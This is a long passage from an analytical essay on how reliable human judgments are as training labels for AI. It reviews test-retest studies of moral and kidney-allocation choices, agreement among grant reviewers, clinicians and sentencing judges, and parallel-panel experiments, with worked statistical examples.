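Random errors in training labels average out in practice, within limits. In the first simulation by Richie and colleagues, the annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.16, yet the model trained on their labels agreed with them better than they agreed with each other. *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth* (2021) reports that many researchers have found deep learning robust to noisy labels, provided that there is enough training data and it is not too noisy. Collections of slow judgments may well be too small.

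A developer with a budget for 500 deliberations can collect one rating on each of 500 cases or average five ratings on each of 100. In simple linear regression, random noise in the ratings adds the same error to the fitted model under both plans. The first plan is usually better for training because it covers more cases. It is much worse for testing because, without repeated ratings of the same case, the developer can't estimate how much label disagreement limits the accuracy a model can score.

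Systematic errors in labels don't average out. *Rule Writing or Annotation* compares ways to build a program that finds noun phrases. Six annotators scored between 86 and 93 out of 100 against an expert standard, and programs trained on each person's labels did about as well as that person. The paper calls the annotator's score an effective upper bound for the program, although in general a program can exceed it by learning to avoid the annotator's random errors. The similarity in scores is to be expected if much of the annotators' error was systematic, but too little training data could also have caused it.

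*Posthoc Verification* also notes that a handful of annotators often produce most of a dataset, and that their biases can severely affect the resulting models. This is a particular risk with slow judgments, because few people are willing to spend days on each label. If six people produce all the training labels, the model may learn their personal habits, and a test set labelled by the same six people will count those habits as correct. Test labels from other people would reveal the problem.

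## The same person judging the same case again

Psychologists use a test–retest design to measure how repeatable a person's judgments are. The same person judges the same cases in two sessions, with the same information each time. For yes/no verdicts, researchers usually report the share of cases that got the same verdict both times. For ratings, they usually report the correlation between the two sessions. If nothing relevant has changed between sessions, the differences in the person's judgments are occasion noise.

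Something relevant has often changed between the two sessions. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of approving each of a set of contested actions whenever she deliberates afresh. Two fresh deliberations would match 58% of the time. But if she remembers her first verdict half the time and repeats it, her verdicts match 79% of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.58), and she looks much more consistent than she is. A second judge has no occasion noise, but between sessions he learns something that changes his verdict on 21% of the cases. His verdicts also match 79% of the time, so nobody could distinguish the two judges by match rate alone, and anyone who treats his mismatches as noise will underrate him.

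A longer gap between sessions weakens people's memory of the cases but gives them more time to learn new things. Researchers usually compromise on a gap of days or weeks and hide the repeats among other cases. This is much harder with slow judgments. Alice is unlikely to forget five days of research on Mitt Romney's record, and even if she forgot her conclusion, she would probably recognise the documents. It is also hard to hide six repeats among fifty other cases when each case takes hours. That may be why the best retest data come from judgments that take seconds or minutes.

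### Repeated choices between kidney patients

AI developers who want a system to reflect people's moral views typically survey each person once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether one survey is enough. They recruited people online for up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, participants chose which patient in each of 60 fictional pairs should receive the only available kidney.

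Boerstler and colleagues ran two versions of the study. In the first, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their child dependents, their past drinking and their past crimes. In the second, they differed in five features, including time on the waiting list and obesity. Six pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features to make repeats harder to recognise. They analysed only participants who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 of 30 in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second.

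Their measure of stability for one person and one pair is

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\text{times the person gave their more common answer}}{\text{times the person saw the pair}}$$

The stability score runs from 50% to 100%, and the remainder is the share of changed answers. On pairs that the researchers designed to be easy, people changed about 1% of their answers or fewer. The abstract gives 10–18% for controversial pairs. Four pairs actually divided the participants, with less than 75% choosing the same patient, and on those people changed an average of 10% to 14% of their answers. Individuals changed between 0% and 50% of their answers, and only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on all six pairs. Few of the changes seem to have been accidental, because people in the second study had to confirm every choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

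Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, a team that overlapped with the earlier one, repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025). Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five planned sessions, and the results cover only them. People who drop out of a survey may be less careful, so the full group's judgments could have been less stable. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Each contained 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session.

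The six repeated pairs came in three levels of difficulty. In the easiest two, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In the next two, each patient had the advantage on two features and they tied on the rest. In the hardest two, each patient had the advantage on four features. The average rate at which people changed their answers ranged from 6% to 20% across the pairs and was clearly lowest for the easiest two.

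These percentages understate how often two sessions would disagree. Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). The measure also overstates stability, especially when people see a pair only a few times, because the researchers identify the usual answer from the same responses they then score. Someone answering by coin flip would appear about 66% stable after six viewings and 59% stable after 20. Participants in the larger study saw each repeated pair six to ten times, while those in Boerstler and colleagues' second study saw it up to 20 times, so the two sets of figures aren't quite comparable.

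The stability of a person's judgments also roughly sets the limit on how accurately a model can predict them (the noise ceiling), unless the model has information about what varies from session to session.

### Close calls and slow answers

Both teams found that people changed their answers most on close calls. To measure closeness, they estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, using the Bradley–Terry model:

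$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})} = \sum_F \beta_F (A_F - B_F)$$

$A_F$ and $B_F$ are the two patients' values on feature *F*, and $\beta_F$ is the weight the person gives it. The sum is the gap between the patients' priority scores, and a gap near zero means the decision is close. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, the rank correlation between the gap and stability was 0.54 on the controversial pairs. The number of differences between the patients mattered much less. People were 99% stable on one pair that differed on all five features, presumably because most of the differences favored the same patient.

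Random noise would also make answers less stable on difficult cases, so the link with difficulty doesn't establish the conclusion Keswani and colleagues draw from such links, that instability is not just "random noise". In the Bradley–Terry model, a person chooses the favoured patient 95% of the time if the gap is 3, 73% of the time if it is 1, and 50% of the time if it is 0. The amount of randomness is the same in all three cases, but it changes the answer more often when the patients are nearly level. In the larger study, part of the link may also come from the method, because people who answer erratically get smaller estimated weights, which makes every pair look like a close call for them. Boerstler and colleagues avoided this problem by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, and they still found the link.

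On each of the three controversial pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual answer. The median was 8 seconds for these answers and 6 seconds for the usual ones. Keswani and colleagues also found a modest association between longer average response times and lower stability. These results do not establish that thinking longer makes people less consistent, which would be a reason to doubt slow judgments.

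But hard cases take longer and are also less stable, so the same pattern could appear even if extra time helped. Here is a made-up example with 100 easy choices and 100 hard ones:

| | Fast answers | Share matching the usual answer | Slow answers | Share matching the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 90 | 98% | 10 | 99% |
| Hard pairs | 30 | 80% | 70 | 84% |
| All pairs | 120 | 94% | 80 | 86% |

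Slow answers are more stable than fast ones when easy and hard pairs are looked at separately. They are less stable overall because most of them are to hard pairs, where answers are less stable.

Comparing answers to the same pair, as Boerstler and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve this, because a pair that is hard for one person can be easy for another. Someone who cares only about the waiting list answers quickly and never changes their mind, so the unusual answers come mainly from people who find the pair difficult. Keswani and colleagues adjusted statistically for each person's estimated difficulty and still found the association, but their estimate is rough, and any difficulty it misses could explain the remaining association. To settle the question, researchers would have to assign thinking time at random, for example by giving the same people ten seconds in some sessions and making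 them wait two minutes in others.

Even a clear answer would be weak evidence for or against the reliability of judgments reached over days of deliberation. In Boerstler and colleagues' studies, the median response time for every repeated pair was 4 to 7 seconds, and answers that took at least nine seconds still averaged under 20. In the larger study, a session of 60 choices lasted about 22 minutes, or 22 seconds per choice. Participants did no research, talked to nobody and had no stake in the outcome.

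### Changed answers and changed rules

A person's answers can vary even when the rule behind them stays the same, and the rule can change without changing the answers to the six repeated pairs. To look for changes in the rule, both teams fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models predicted the same answers for new pairs.

In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. But 60 answers are too few to determine anyone's rule exactly, so the models would disagree somewhat even if nobody's rule changed. To measure this effect, the researchers simulated a judge who applied one fixed set of priorities to the same choices without error. Models of that judge's sessions agreed 89% of the time. More than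 half of the 20% disagreement could therefore come from the fitting procedure, although a judge with different priorities might give a somewhat different figure. The rest combines real changes of rule with random answers, which also distort the fitted models.

Keswani and colleagues split their 404 participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models. This gave four groups:

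| Answers to repeated pairs | Fitted models | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with fairly simple rules, which became simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more complex rules, which became simpler |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features, with shifting weights |

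People in the first two groups relied increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have tired of reading all eight features. Keswani and colleagues point out that a developer would want to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but that the choices look the same either way.

The last group is also ambiguous, because the fitted weights would shift whether people kept revising their priorities or answered purely at random. The researchers measure this shifting by adding up the changes from session to session, so the total can only grow over time, and its growth is not evidence of a trend. People in this group also answered faster than people with unstable answers but stable models, which is consistent with careless answering.

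Some evidence points to real change in people's views. Models trained on two of a person's sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were, though the rank correlation was only −0.12. If views were fixed and errors random, the gap would make no difference. For the doubly unstable group, predictions from a model trained on one session also tended to get worse over the later sessions, whereas random errors alone would make them equally bad throughout. This trend was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and narrowly missed significance for the second.

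Unstable participants were generally harder to predict. When each person had their own neural network, the average error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the doubly unstable group than for the doubly stable one, and 11 points higher than for the two mixed groups. Part of the 16-point gap is unavoidable, because the unstable participants' labels used to test the networks were themselves less repeatable. Keswani and colleagues also trained one language model, GPT-2, on half of everybody's answers pooled together. This reduced the gap between the doubly unstable and doubly stable groups to 5 points, mainly because the pooled model apparently missed much of what was distinctive about the stable people. Its error rates were higher than those of the individual networks for every group.

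### Professionals and moral dilemmas

Ashton (2000) reviewed research on the test–retest reliability of human judgment, most of it from medicine and psychology, weather forecasting, personnel management and business. The studies varied greatly in design and quality. Average reliability differed between fields, and also between internal consistency (roughly, agreement within one sitting) and temporal stability (roughly, agreement across sittings), so a single figure for "expert reliability" would mean little. Ashton concluded that knowledge of this basic property of judgment was "quite meager".

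For *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced consultants to estimate how many hours they would need for programming tasks on a system they had all worked on before. The consultants estimated 60 tasks in three half-day sessions about a month apart, and six of the tasks appeared twice. Each session was planned to last about four hours, or roughly 12 minutes per estimate, but the consultants could take longer. Six of the seven reported spending at least as much time as they normally would.

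When a person estimated the same task twice, the higher estimate exceeded the lower by a median of 50% and a mean of 71%. One consultant estimated 80 hours for a task and later estimated 30. All seven people at least doubled or halved an estimate at some point. Even so, the correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7, because everyone could tell large tasks from small ones. A model trained on such estimates could learn to rank tasks fairly well, but the estimates would not give it a stable target for the number of hours.

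Adding up each person's estimates for all six tasks reduced the typical difference from 50% to 36%, because some of the errors cancelled out. Grimstad and Jørgensen also calculated that this inconsistency would produce an average error of about 20% even if the actual time needed always fell midway between a person's two estimates.

A consultant could be consistent without being accurate. The most consistent one, whose repeated estimates typically differed by 11%, had been off by a median of 81% in an earlier experiment. With seven people, the study can't establish whether consistency and accuracy generally go together, because removing that one person reverses the sign of the correlation.

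Twelve minutes is much closer to deliberation than six seconds, but the software estimates were still far from repeatable. The kidney choices and the software estimates differ in almost everything besides time, so comparing them can't show how time affects repeatability.

For moral questions, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong repeated six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it. They rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with the characters' names changed to make the repeats less obvious. Among the 288 people analysed, the correlation between the two ratings averaged 0.66 across the dilemmas, the same figure that Helzer and colleagues had reported in 2017. (It compares people within one dilemma, so it shows how well they kept their places relative to one another.)

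About half of the ratings changed, usually by a point or two. On average, 14% of all ratings crossed the midpoint, meaning that the person switched from favouring the sacrifice to opposing it, or the reverse. The figure ranged from 8% to 20% depending on the dilemma, close to the range for the kidney choices. More than half of the participants reversed at least one of their six verdicts.

*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people's judgments about dilemmas like these were about as stable as their answers to two questionnaires about their general moral views, on each of three measures. Moral judgments that people make quickly therefore seem to vary by a similar amount even when the question doesn't deliberately set moral concerns against each other.

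### Telling a change of mind from noise

A considered change of mind should differ from noise in how long it lasts, which direction it goes, and whether the person can explain it. A third session is the cleanest test of how long the change lasts.

Suppose a judge gives different verdicts on an action in the first two of three sessions. If she changed her mind for good, the switch will persist, meaning her third verdict will match her second. If her chance of approving the action never changed, she was equally likely to give the first two verdicts in either order. With a constant 90% chance of approval, for example, 90% of switches to approval persist but only 10% of switches to rejection do, and the two kinds are equally common. So if all switches were noise, half would persist on average across both directions, whatever the chance of approval. If 70% persist, a simple estimate is that 40%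 of the switches were lasting, since all of those persist and half of the other 60% do so by chance.

A similar calculation works for ratings. Let $c_{12}$ be the correlation between one judge's ratings of many cases in sessions 1 and 2, and so on for the other pairs of sessions. Let *r* be the reliability within a session, and $s_{12}$ the correlation between the judge's underlying views in the two sessions, without the noise. If reliability is constant and each change of view is independent of earlier ones, then

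$$c_{12} = r\,s_{12}, \qquad c_{23} = r\,s_{23}, \qquad c_{13} = r\,s_{12}\,s_{23}$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

$$r = \frac{c_{12}\,c_{23}}{c_{13}}$$

Suppose neighbouring sessions correlate at 0.70, like the software estimates. The correlation between the first and third sessions then determines how much of the instability is noise:

| Correlation of sessions 1 and 3 | Reliability within a session | Correlation of underlying views between neighbouring sessions |
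|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The instability is all noise in the top row and all real change in the judge's views in the bottom row. With only two sessions, these three judges would look identical.

Memory can bias both calculations. A judge who remembers her second verdict better than her first will tend to repeat it, which makes an accidental switch look permanent. A lasting change can also come from something other than further thought, as when a participant gets bored in the second session and reads only one feature from then on.

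Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third session, and 241 provided usable answers. The odds of a change in rating between the second and third sessions were about three times as high if the person had already changed that rating once. For changes of side, they were about five times as high. This suggests that many of the changes came from people who were undecided, since considered changes should have been more stable. A minority of the changes may still have lasted, because the comparison doesn't show how many third ratings stayed with the second and how many went back to the first. Ratings were slightly more stable between the later two sessions, with a correlation of 0.74 and 12% reversals, possibly because some people had made up their minds or had begun to remember their answers.

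The direction of changes offers a second test of whether they are noise. If 20 of 100 judges switch sides on an action between two sessions, noise alone would produce roughly ten switches each way. If 17 switch from approval to rejection and only three switch the other way, noise is a very unlikely explanation. The judges may have found a good argument for rejection, but a news story or a change in the wording could have the same effect. Balanced switches don't prove that the changes were only noise, because people can find good reasons on both sides.

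Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested whether people had just become more confident by looking at the direction in which their ratings changed. Among ratings that changed without reaching or crossing the midpoint, 45% became more extreme, about what chance would produce. In the kidney data, people clearly shifted towards simpler rules, but it was still impossible to tell whether this came from fatigue or reflection.

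The remaining explanation is that people had their own reasons for changing their ratings. Nearly half of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them with someone outside the study, and 16% said they had changed their mind as a result. But this 16% accounted for only about 17% of the changed ratings between the first two sessions, so they changed their ratings hardly more often than everybody else. People who scored higher on tests of open-minded or reflective thinking were not consistently more likely to change their ratings either. Either most changes had no considered reason behind them, or a yes/no question asked weeks later is a poor way to detect such reasons.

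People's descriptions of how they decide can be inaccurate too. Keswani and colleagues asked participants who finished all five sessions to score how much each feature had influenced them, then compared those scores with the participants' choices. The mismatch was greatest among those with the most stable answers, who seem to have used few features but reported that many had influenced them.

Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show why someone changed their judgment, so developers need to collect people's reasoning as well. This is easier with slow judgments, because a person who researches a claim for days can keep notes on what they read and why it mattered. In each session, they would need to write down their reasons before seeing their earlier verdict, or they might invent an explanation for the difference. Alice's second set of notes could then show whether she had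 considered the budget totals and decided they were irrelevant, or had never found them. If she had never found them, her new verdict would owe more to the order of her search results than to a change of mind.

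## Different people judging the same case alone

Even if Alice reached the same verdict in every session, Bob could research the claim just as carefully and consistently reach a different one. Research funders routinely collect independent judgments of the same case. They usually ask a few scientists to read, score and write a critique of each grant proposal before anyone meets to discuss it.

### Scientists scoring grant proposals

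In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the US. Experienced NIH reviewers assessed 25 real applications, all of which the NIH had funded. According to UW–Madison, the team's university, some had won funding straight away and the rest only after revision.

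The reviewers gave 83 scores, about three per application. The estimated reliability of a single score was 0 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14). Pier and colleagues concluded that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports a similarly low Krippendorff's alpha of 0.08 for individual scores before a panel discussion.

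Part of the disagreement came from how reviewers turned their criticisms into scores. In *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), one of the investigators says that each reviewer was internally consistent, but that different reviewers translated the number of weaknesses into a score differently. Suppose two reviewers each list five weaknesses in a proposal. On the NIH's scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst), one might give it a 2 and the other a 5, even though both would give a worse score to a proposal with ten weaknesses. A model trained on the scores would be learning from a much larger disagreement than the critiques show.

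Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that funded applications are a poor test of reviewers. These 25 came from roughly the top 18% of submissions, so they probably differed little in quality, which lowers reliability. The estimate can also be exactly zero by chance when each application has only a few reviewers. In two datasets covering the full range of submissions, of 72 and 2,076 applications, they found reliabilities above 0.6. These figures are probably for scores averaged over about three reviewers, since earlier studies of unrestricted submissions found reliabilities between 0.14 and 0.41 for a single review. If so, a single review would have a reliability of about 0.33.

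By a rough calculation, this objection explains the result best if the NIH was already good at picking the best applications. Assume that quality follows a bell curve and that a single review has a reliability of 0.33 over the full range of applications. If the NIH had funded exactly the best 18%, only about 21% of the original variance in quality would remain among them, and a fresh review would have a reliability of 0.09, which is within the confidence interval. If it had instead funded the 18% with the best average from three such reviews, some weaker applications would have got through by luck. About 53% of the variance would then remain, and the reliability would be 0.21, which is above the interval.

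Studies of other funders suggest that reliability is low but not zero. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Even a perfect predictor of the underlying scores would therefore correlate at only 0.42 to 0.54 with one reviewer's scores. The funders would need 8 to 14 independent reviewers per application to raise the reliability of the average score to 0.75.

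The Foundation Dam had the lowest reliability of the funders, even though its reviewers' scores were the closest together. On a seven-point scale, their scores differed from an application's mean score by only 0.54 points on average. But most of its applications got similar scores, so small disagreements were enough to change the ranking. The same problem could affect *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, which found very high agreement among independent reviewers for a European Union research scheme. The paper suggests that the high quality of the proposals may be part of the reason.

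Most of the disagreement among reviewers in Norway arose from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications. Hesselberg and colleagues estimate that adjusting scores for each reviewer's overall harshness would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. If the same is true of the NIH, developers could not remove most of the disagreement just by subtracting each reviewer's average score.

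### Clinicians rating the same medical records

How well people agree also depends on what they judge. In *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997), geriatricians and nurse practitioners reviewed the medical records of 313 frail older adults, and 180 of the records had two independent reviewers. They rated the process of care (how well staff managed the patient) and its outcome (how the patient fared), both overall and for eight conditions, such as arthritis. Five of the outcome ratings had a reliability above 0.40, but none of the process ratings did.

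The process ratings were less reliable for three reasons. Reviewers struggled to tell well-managed patients from badly managed ones, individual reviewers had their own systematic biases, and physicians' ratings differed systematically from those of nurse practitioners. The paper recommends putting more emphasis on outcomes, among other remedies. This would make the ratings more repeatable, but a patient can get worse despite excellent care, so outcome ratings measure something other than the quality of care. A model trained on outcome ratings to recognise good decisions would learn to favour decisions that turned out well, including lucky ones.

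Hofer, Asch and colleagues (2004), in *Profiling quality of care*, tried to make reviews of medical records more reliable by giving physicians a more structured form. The physicians still used their own judgment about what counted as good care, and rated it from 1 (very good) to 6 (very poor). *Profiling quality of care* divides the variance in their ratings into three parts:

| Condition | Differences between records | Reviewers' overall harshness | Remaining noise |
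|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 46% | 9% | 44% |
| Diabetes | 46% | 18% | 36% |
| Chronic lung disease | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| Acute illness | 16% | 20% | 64% |

The first column of figures shows the reliability of a single review. It was higher for high blood pressure and diabetes, where physicians have stronger evidence about which treatments work. Physicians may find it easier to agree about care when research has established what they should do. But with only four conditions, other explanations are hard to rule out. For example, the quality of care may have varied more from patient to patient for diabetes than for acute illness.

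Differences in reviewers' overall harshness mattered a good deal here, unlike in the Norwegian data. For chronic lung disease, they accounted for more of the variance than differences between the records did. Eliminating the differences in harshness would raise the reliability of a single review from 0.26 to 0.38. For acute illness, it would raise reliability only from 0.16 to 0.20, because most of the noise there has other sources. Averaging reviews would also help, but reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take four reviewers per record for diabetes and 16 for acute illness.

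### Judges sentencing offenders

Two judges don't normally sentence the same offender, so researchers either compare judges' averages over many real cases or give judges imaginary cases. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared the average prison sentences of US federal judges with similar caseloads. In 1986–87, the expected difference between two typical judges was about 17%, or 4.9 months. Federal sentencing guidelines then limited judges' discretion, and in 1988–93 the difference was about 11%, or 3.9 months. The difference fell less in months than as a percentage because the average sentence became longer.

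These figures capture only differences in overall harshness, so disagreement about individual offenders could be much larger than 17%.

A noise audit can measure this disagreement directly by giving many professionals the same cases, as Kahneman and his colleagues did with insurance underwriters. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981) did the same with 264 federal judges in *Sentence Decisionmaking*. Each judge sentenced the same 16 imaginary offenders, half bank robbers and half fraudsters, based on seven facts about each, such as age, criminal record and plea. Because every judge had the same information about an offender, the researchers could attribute differences in that offender's sentences to the judges.

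The design has limits as a test of careful judgment. The whole interview averaged 90 minutes and included many other questions, so judges had less than six minutes on average to decide each sentence. They also had fewer facts than in a real case. Clancy and colleagues acknowledge that more information might have reduced some of the disagreement, though they cite evidence that people who make sentencing and parole decisions rely on only about five factors.

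Clancy and colleagues also say their results probably understate disparity, because they didn't measure how a judge's sentences change over time. But the spread they measured among judges already includes some of that variation, because a judge who wavers might have given a different sentence on another day.

### Whether expertise or time brings people closer

Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement in reviews by specialists in the subject of the application than in other reviews, although they had predicted less. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers with more expertise agreed no better on which applications deserved funding, and that their scores were slightly further apart. Specialists may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ. They may also get the most complicated applications,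 in which case their disagreement would be weak evidence about the effect of expertise itself.

In the Norwegian data, effort looks a little more helpful. Reviewers whose role required a more in-depth assessment disagreed roughly 6% less than ordinary panel members, other things being equal. Hesselberg and colleagues take this as a sign that time and effort reduce disagreement more dependably than expertise does. But outside specialists also counted as in-depth reviewers, and combining the two estimates shows that these specialists still disagreed roughly 10% more than panel members.

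Even the 6% could come from how the researchers measured disagreement. They took the distance between each score and the application's average score. This distance tends to be smaller with fewer reviewers, because each score makes up more of the average. Going from four reviewers to three reduces it by about 6% even if people disagree as much as before. The statistical model didn't adjust for the number of reviewers, so the in-depth reviews might look more consistent only because each application had fewer of them. The estimate for specialists has the same weakness.

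None of these studies randomly assigned people to spend more or less time on a case, so they can't show whether extra time brings their judgments closer together. This matters because funders may reserve their most thorough reviews for particular kinds of application. A better test would randomly give half of each application's reviewers an hour and the rest a full day, and keep all of them from conferring. Training is another possible remedy, but Hesselberg and colleagues cite a review that found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, with no clear evidence that any method works.

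An experiment on deliberation time would have to measure reliability as well as the spread between people's answers, since both can rise at once. If most people first answer about 50% to a difficult political claim, as Alice did, their answers may be much further apart after research, but only because their first answers contained almost no information.

Suppose quick ratings of many cases have a variance of 1 between cases and 1 between people rating the same case, so their reliability is 0.50. With more time, people commit to stronger views, and the two variances rise to 9 and 3. People now disagree more about each case, but reliability has risen to 0.75 because the differences between cases have grown even more. If the variance between cases had stayed at 1, reliability would have fallen to 0.25.

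### Error, ambiguity and values

People who judge the same case differently may have made mistakes, understood the question differently or cared about different things. More time would probably help most with mistakes. A physician who misses an abnormal blood test in a long medical record would presumably change her rating if someone pointed it out.

Averaging people's judgments works well when they make different mistakes, but badly when they all make the same one, such as overlooking a test result because it is on the last page of the record.

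Averaging doesn't help when the question is ambiguous. Suppose 100 people research whether Mitt Romney "cut" the state's government. Half think this refers to the budget and give the claim a 0% chance of being true. The other half think it refers to the number of employees and say 80%. The average is 40%, which is wrong for either reading, and asking another thousand people would make the average more precise without correcting it. Asking separately about the budget and the number of employees would give two answers that nearly everyone accepts.

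The NIH reviewers' scores may have been ambiguous in a similar way, since a proposal with five weaknesses could be a 2 or a 5 depending on what the reviewer thought the numbers meant. A funder could define each score and give examples. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and such examples, although they expect only modest improvements. Anyone rewriting a question also has to avoid replacing it with an easier one, as happens when reviewers rate patients' outcomes because they can't agree about the patients' care.

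Neither remedy resolves a disagreement about values. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback are persuaded by the evidence that differences in sentencing philosophy were the main source of unwarranted disparity before the federal guidelines. For some imaginary offenders, Clancy and colleagues asked judges directly about their sentencing goals, including deterrence, rehabilitation and retribution. Two judges can agree on every fact about a robber and still give different sentences because one wants to keep him away from the public and the other wants to reform him.

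Suppose 60% of judges would give this robber ten years for the sake of public safety, and 40% would give him two years and treatment. The average is 6.8 years, which neither group supports. A majority vote would produce a sentence that some judges support, but a majority of five randomly chosen judges would choose the two-year sentence about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for 101 judges. The larger vote is a far more reliable label, but adding judges doesn't make the 40% any more mistaken, and a model trained on the majority verdict would learn nothing about their view.

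Rewriting the question can remove this disagreement from the data without resolving it. If the instructions told judges to consider only public safety, their sentences would be more alike, but whoever wrote the instructions would have decided that rehabilitation doesn't matter. The federal guidelines may have worked partly this way, making sentences more similar by leaving judges less choice, even if judges disagreed as much as ever about what the sentences should be.

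In a blog post on peer review, Hill discusses Lee's argument that some differences between reviewers are legitimate, and concludes that averaging their scores too early throws away useful information. Hill would rather have reviewers explore their differences together. Developers who want to keep people's judgments independent could instead record each person's verdict and reasons separately. They would still have to decide whose values the model should follow, or how to combine them, because collecting more labels wouldn't settle that.

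Many disagreements will have more than one of these causes, but researchers can partly separate the causes without letting people confer. Suppose two people disagree on 100 cases. The researchers first give each person the facts the other relied on, without revealing the other's verdict, and 45 disagreements disappear. They then spell out what the question means, and another 30 disappear. The remaining 25 are the most likely to reflect differences in values, though some may be mistakes in reasoning that no additional fact would correct.

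## Separate panels deliberating on the same case

People usually agree more closely after they discuss a case. They may have corrected one another's mistakes, as when one physician points out a test result that the others missed. But they may simply have adapted to each other, in which case another group could have settled just as firmly on a different verdict.

Suppose the five members of a panel score a proposed action from 0 to 10. They start at 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and after discussion all end at 4. Perhaps the member who started at 4 knew an important fact. A second panel would probably end near 4 too if one of its members also knew the fact. Or perhaps that member was just stubborn, and a second panel whose most stubborn member started at 7 would end at 7. The first panel's scores are the same either way, so they can't show which explanation is right.

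To find out whether separate panels would agree, researchers have to give the same cases to at least two panels that have no contact with each other and compare the verdicts. This parallel-panel design works best if they assign people to panels at random, so that the panels don't differ systematically in expertise or outlook. If they also record everyone's private scores before the panels meet, they can check whether discussion made the panels agree more with each other or only made members of the same panel agree more.

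### Four panels reviewing the same grant applications

The alpha of 0.08 that Carnes and Pier reported for individual NIH reviewers comes from an experiment of this kind, which Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) describe in full in *Your comments are meaner than your score*. They recruited 42 experienced reviewers, divided them into four panels, and had them review a shared pool of 25 cancer research applications. In each panel, three assigned reviewers critiqued each application and gave it a preliminary score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). As at the NIH, each panel then discussed only the half of its applications with the best average preliminary scores, for about 15 minutes each. The three assigned reviewers announced their final scores, and the other members scored privately, normally within the announced range.

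Krippendorff's alpha developed very differently within and between panels:

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

The first row is what independent reviewers would produce. The between-panel figures compare averages, which are less noisy than single scores. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the averages of three reviewers with a reliability of 0.09 should have a reliability of 0.23. If the reviewers had still been independent after the discussion, the 0.55 in the second row would imply agreement of about 0.79 between panels, but the actual figure was 0.10.

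Pier and colleagues had expected the panels to agree more after discussion, but discussion seems to have left agreement between panels near zero. On the discussed applications, it was already −0.01 beforehand. The last column suggests that agreement fell, but much of this decline comes from a change in the set of applications, since the 0.23 covers all of them and final scores exist only for those that a panel discussed.

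The gap between the highest and lowest panel average for an application also grew, from 0.7 to 1.3 points. This comparison has a similar weakness. A panel discussed an application only if its preliminary average was good, so the preliminary averages in the comparison were bound to be fairly close together, and the gap was likely to widen once people reconsidered their scores.

The comparison between panels after discussion also rests on only 12 applications. All four panels discussed two of them, three panels discussed five, and two panels discussed the other five. That is enough to show that agreement can rise sharply within panels without rising between them, but not that discussion makes panels disagree more with each other.

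Videotapes of the meetings suggest how members of a panel came to agree. Two panels gave one application, which the researchers call "Molloy", the same preliminary average of 3.0. In the first panel, all three assigned reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair remarked that this was a very good score given the serious concerns members had raised. One reviewer then moved to the worse score of 5, the other two followed, and the panel's final average was 5.0. The second panel's average stayed at 3.0. The first panel had already discussed the concerns its chair mentioned, so the change seems to have had more to do with how members understood a 4 than with new information about the research.

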